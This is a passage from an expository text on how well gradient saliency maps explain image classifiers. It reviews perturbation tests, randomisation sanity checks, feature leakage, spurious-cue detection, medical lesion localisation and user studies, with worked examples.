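If the replacement is made only to calculate the map, the map describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction. Training with the softplus from the start avoids this mismatch. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained this way, with weight decay and a penalty on curvature, had gradient maps that changed much less when random noise altered the image. Accuracy fell slightly when β was below 5.

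## What experiments show about saliency maps as explanations

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, but many experiments on saliency maps remove large parts of an image or compare the map with an object's outline. The results are hard to interpret unless we know whether the experiment measures sensitivity, contribution or something else.

### Replacing the highest-ranked regions

In 2015 Samek and colleagues compared gradient maps, the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation on 5,040 images from each of three collections. One was ImageNet, and the other two, MIT Places and SUN397, contain photographs of scenes. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the regions with the map, and replaced the top 100 one after another with random colours. Each region covers 0.157% of the image, so the replacements covered 15.7% in total. The measure of quality is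 the average fall in the predicted class's score:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right] \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is 100, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A map does well if the regions it ranks first are the ones whose replacement lowers the classifier's score most.

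Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections, the deconvnet came second, and the gradient maps came last. The gradient maps did worse than a random order on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least for the first replacements.

Samek and colleagues used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both collections of scenes. They suggest that the SUN397 photographs lie outside the range of images it learned from, so the derivatives describe its behaviour on inputs where training had little influence. This is plausible, but they didn't train a classifier on SUN397 to check it.

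A short calculation shows which notion the test measures. To first order, replacing a pixel's value $x$ with $r$ lowers the score by $g(x - r)$, where $g$ is the pixel's derivative. If $r$ is random between 0 and 1, the average fall is $g(x - 0.5)$, with a standard deviation of $|g|/\sqrt{12}$, or about $0.29|g|$:

| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Average fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
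| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.15 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

A saliency map ranks A first, but a map that ranks B first scores better on the test. The average fall in the score is the pixel's contribution relative to a mid-grey reference, while the size of the derivative predicts only how widely the results scatter. Samek and colleagues repeated the replacements ten times to reduce this scatter. They also point out that following a gradient lowers the score by changing the image in one particular direction, whereas they were looking for regions where almost any change destroys the prediction.

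All five researchers had helped invent the winning method. They argue that the test doesn't favour it, because the test assumes only that a good map ranks regions by their relevance to the classification. Another concern is that the score may fall because a patch of random colours looks unlike anything in the training photographs, rather than because information is missing.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by taking the replacement patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, which preserves the local colours. They replaced 30 regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used three newer networks. Gradient maps again did much worse than layer-wise relevance propagation. This study comes largely from the same group.

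Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also did badly in the 2022 test, although both aim to measure contribution. The gradient's poor results therefore can't be due only to its measuring sensitivity instead of contribution. Noise in the derivatives is probably another cause, since all three methods depend on them.

Samek and colleagues also compared file sizes, reasoning that a good map should be sparse and not random. Saved as PNG images, the gradient maps averaged 177 to 183 kB, the deconvnet maps 164 to 167 kB, and the relevance maps 154 to 155 kB. With JPEG compression the gap was proportionally wider, at 22 to 25 kB for the gradient and 13 to 14 kB for relevance propagation. These figures confirm that gradient maps are noisier, but file size doesn't measure accuracy, since a completely black map would have the smallest file.

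### Resetting the weights and shuffling the labels

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. The test randomizes the weights block by block, from the output back towards the image, and compares the new map with the original after each step.

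Gradient maps changed, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture however many blocks had random weights.

A second test trains a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. The network can still reach over 95% accuracy on those images by memorising them, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Its gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

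The two tests check only a minimum requirement, that the map depends on the weights and on the relation between images and labels. They don't measure sensitivity or contribution. The plain gradient meets this requirement almost by definition, since it is calculated from the weights. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that the bright pixels are important.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. In the ImageNet network, the absolute values still resembled the original map after several blocks had random weights, and the outline of a bird remained visible. With the signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

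Multiplying two unrelated gradients by the same image can produce maps whose absolute values are correlated only because they share that image. If half the image's pixels are 0 and half are 1, and the gradients are random, both products are zero at the same pixels, so their absolute values have a rank correlation of about 0.86. The signed products have a correlation of zero, because a pixel that is positive in one map is equally likely to be positive or negative in the other.

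The photograph can also show through in a plain gradient map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* demonstrates this with a single convolutional layer whose outputs are added up. A simpler version works on a row of grey pixels:

$$S = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - x_{i+1})$$

Suppose the row is dark (0.2) on the left and bright (0.9) on the right. The unit that spans the edge receives 2 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5 and is off, while all the others are on. Away from the edge and the ends of the row, every pixel has a derivative of 2 − 1 = 1. The last dark pixel has a derivative of −1 and the first bright pixel has 2, so the map is brightest at the edge. This network is untrained and has no classes to distinguish. When a map traces an object's outline, the outline may therefore come from the convolution and not from anything the network has learned about the object.

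### Changing the class

If saliency maps explain class scores, an image's map for "panda" should differ from its map for "bus". Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they picked two classes at random, made a map for each class with VGG-16, and calculated the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for deconvnet or guided backpropagation maps.

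They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two barely changed.

In another experiment, VGG-16 kept its trained weights up to a chosen layer and had random weights in the later layers. Maps from guided backpropagation changed as more convolutional layers kept their trained weights. But the maps hardly differed between trained and random weights in the final, fully connected layers, although those layers turn the detected patterns into class scores. Nie and colleagues found that, under the altered ReLU rules, the units at the start of the fully connected layers all send back nearly the same picture. The map for each class combines these pictures with non-negative weights, so the maps for all classes look much the same.

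These results rule out guided backpropagation and the deconvnet as explanations of why VGG-16 preferred one class to another. They are weaker evidence for the gradient. The distance between gradient maps was also large when VGG-16 had random weights and its classes meant nothing. The panda's gradient map might also have changed even if the label had not, since small random noise is enough to change the ranking of pixels in an ordinary network's map.

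### Objections to the randomisation tests

Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that the signs of Integrated Gradients carry meaning, and that the method passes the weight test when the signs are kept. Binder and colleagues repeat this objection, although *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did report results both with and without signs. The signed comparison is appropriate for a method that measures contribution. An ordinary saliency map has no signs, so only the comparison of magnitudes is relevant to it.

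Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the outcome also depends on the task. They made images containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to name and differed from those of a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as well as the plain gradient did. Its earlier failures may therefore be partly due to test images in which the object was the only thing to highlight.

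The main objection of Binder and colleagues is that a meaningless map can get an excellent score. One common measure of how much a map has changed is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as a large change and so as a good result. A random number generator would pass. The derivatives of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, so the gradient's good score may be partly due to its noisiness.

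They also argue that a correct map should sometimes change little after the reset, because the scores it explains may hardly change. Residual connections carry signals past the layers with random weights, and in a ResNet-34 the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals after one layer was reset.

Even without residual connections, the layers below the reset respond much more strongly to some regions than others. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a layer with random weights. When the strong group's total contribution to a unit in that layer is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output regardless of the weights above them.

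Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the network's parameters. They recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes. They have an interest in this conclusion because layer-wise relevance propagation scores poorly on the test, but the argument about noise is easy to verify and seems right.

Researchers still use the randomisation test to support stronger conclusions than it justifies. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between a new vision transformer's maps before and after randomisation, and takes them as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low correlations don't show this, because maps of pure noise would produce them too.

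The two kinds of test also give conflicting results for guided backpropagation. It did far better than the gradient in the experiment with blurred patches, but it fails the weight test and barely responds to the class. Both results can be correct, because guided backpropagation highlights edges and textures, and blurring those probably lowers the score of almost any class the image might belong to. A map can locate the informative parts of a photograph without explaining why the classifier chose one class over another.

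According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. When methods disagree this much, the choice of test can easily determine which one looks best.

### Features that appear elsewhere in other images

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tests the assumption that pixels with larger derivatives are more relevant to the prediction. It measures DiffROAR, the accuracy of networks retrained on the highest-ranked pixels minus the accuracy of networks retrained on the lowest-ranked pixels. DiffROAR should be positive if the assumption holds.

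The results varied with the data and the network:

- For fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, DiffROAR was positive.
- For fully connected networks on pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking could be no better than a random one.
- For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative when the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. The pixels with the smallest derivatives then carried more information about the class than those with the largest.

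Networks trained to resist adversarial changes did better throughout. On the house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, their DiffROAR values were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of ordinary networks. Ordinary networks do not always have negative values; Gong and colleagues found a small positive one for a standard EfficientNet. Like ROAR, DiffROAR depends on what the retrained networks learn, which may differ from what the original network used.

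The paper therefore adds a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image consists of a signal block and a null block, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block always contains a square with diagonal lines, regardless of the class.

Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block, the one without the digit, changed almost none of their predictions. The robust networks' gradient maps highlighted only the digit, but the ordinary networks' maps highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' maps also highlighted only the digit. The paper calls the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the map of one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

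A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and determines the class, and all the others are 0. The score

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every such input correctly by its sign. If the signal is $x_3 = 1$, the gradient is still 1 for all of the first five inputs. The paper proves that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same problem. It shows that a solution with the largest possible margin between the classes exists whose gradient is equally large at every possible position of the signal and zero elsewhere. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved in this way.

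The gradient in this example correctly measures sensitivity, because raising $x_1$ would raise the score just as much as raising $x_3$. It fails only as a measure of contribution, whereas multiplying it by the input gives 1 for $x_3$ and 0 for the rest. The same distinction applies to BlockMNIST, where digit-shaped ink might well affect the score wherever it appears, and to Birchfield's planted square, where the map had a bright spot even for images without the square.

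The example also suggests why robust training helps. The paper trained its robust network on changes of up to 0.35 to each input. An attacker with this budget can lower the sum above from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and so reverse the classification. A score that ignores small values is safe:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.35) \right]$$

With $x_3 = 1$ and the other values 0, this score is 0.65, and the worst attack lowers it only to 0.30. The score's gradient is 1 for $x_3$ and 0 for the other inputs, because the units for the empty positions are off. The saliency map for the paper's robust network likewise highlighted only the position that held the signal. Training for robustness made sensitivity match contribution, but it did so by producing a different classifier.

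### Finding a cue that nobody has pointed out

Developers often want saliency maps to reveal when a network has learned to rely on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps do this, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

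They used a test that didn't involve saliency maps to confirm that each network relied on its cue. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as spurious if this moved more than 85% of the images to the cue's class, and as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for every cue and class.

They then compared maps by SSIM. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the averages for plain gradient maps and the text tag:

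| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row shows that gradient maps mark a visible tag when the network relies on it. The second row shows that they match the tag nearly as well when the network ignores it, and even better for the dogs. A bright tag in a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores when the network relied on the tag, but it also had the highest scores for hands, knees and dogs when the network ignored it.

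The third row concerns somebody who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem in this case. The similarity scores alone don't establish this, because a low score means the two networks' maps did differ. The stronger reason is that two equally sound networks can also have very different maps, and a developer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

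All the methods tested had trouble with the blurred background, even when the test images contained it. A blur covers a large area and has no distinctive shape for a map to outline.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this negative finding. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective after all. The disagreement concerns unknown cues. When a cue is already suspected, adding it and looking at the predictions is a more direct test than any map, and Adebayo and colleagues used this test to label their networks.

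### Locating lesions in photographs of the retina

In medicine, experts can outline the lesions that a good map should mark. Quellec, Charrière and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, trained networks to decide whether a photograph of the retina called for referral to a specialist. The training labels applied to whole photographs and didn't show where the lesions were. The researchers then checked the maps against lesions that four experts had outlined in 89 other photographs.

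The table gives the average share of lesions found as the permitted number of false alarms per image rises from 0 to 10, for one of their three networks:

| Map | Hard exudates | Cotton-wool spots | Microaneurysms | Haemorrhages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with a norm | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.308 | 0.412 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.582 | 0.750 | 0.314 | 0.526 |
| Gradient with constant hue | 0.694 | 0.747 | 0.412 | 0.523 |
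| Gradient with constant hue, sparse training | 0.711 | 0.809 | 0.500 | 0.614 |

The ordinary gradient map ranked last for every type of lesion. Quellec and colleagues explain that it also marks things that could be made to look like lesions. A speck of dust on the lens may resemble a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and changing one of the speck's colour channels could increase the resemblance. Healthy tissue beside a lesion also has a large derivative, because changing its colour would make the lesion look bigger. The map correctly shows which changes would affect the score, but a doctor wants to know where the disease is.

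Their remedy is to allow only changes that multiply a pixel's three colour values by the same factor. If $g_c$ are the pixel's derivatives and $x_c$ its colour values, the sensitivity to this factor is

$$\Big| \sum_c g_c\, x_c \Big|$$

This is the absolute value of gradient times input, added up over the channels, so the remedy in effect replaces sensitivity with the size of an estimated contribution. Zero also happens to be a good reference value here, because Quellec and colleagues subtract the local background colour from each photograph before feeding it to the network. Healthy tissue therefore has values close to zero and stays dark in the map, even where its derivatives are large.

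Blood vessels close to a lesion still often appeared in the maps by mistake, because pooling layers merge neighbouring positions and the vessel shares the lesion's large derivatives in the later layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation has the same problem. Quellec and colleagues reduced the error by penalising the map's total brightness during training. The average lesion score rose from 0.499 to 0.600, while the area under the curve for the referral decision barely changed, from 0.948 to 0.947. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the two scores to 0.375 and 0.546, respectively.

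The absolute scores are hard to judge because the experts had mainly outlined the obvious lesions, so some of the false alarms were probably real lesions that nobody had marked. Agreement with the outlines also doesn't prove that a map shows what the network relies on, since the network might use other signs of disease. The networks are a decade old, but the reason a gradient marks look-alikes applies to newer ones too.

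### Studies with people

An accurate map may still not help the person who looks at it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues.

Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious classifiers a median rating of 3, with or without the warning, compared with 4 among those who saw only the predictions. The maps may have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject a faulty classifier. The only group that did, giving a median rating of 2, had received the warning and seen TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defined in advance. The study didn't include plain gradient maps, which are noisier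 than SmoothGrad maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images.

People can also read too much into a map. Researchers who study programs that learn to play video games often infer a program's strategy from the maps of a few frames. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues found that only 7% of such interpretations had been tested experimentally.

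They instead add up the map's values over each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and track these totals for a fixed set of images during training. Because the images don't change, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights and not from edges in the picture. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, but they repeat their key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that alters the input.

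They treated the totals as hypotheses to test against behaviour. In the game Breakout, for example, they changed the colours of the bricks and the score display to see whether differences between the maps of four learning algorithms matched differences in how well the programs handled the change.
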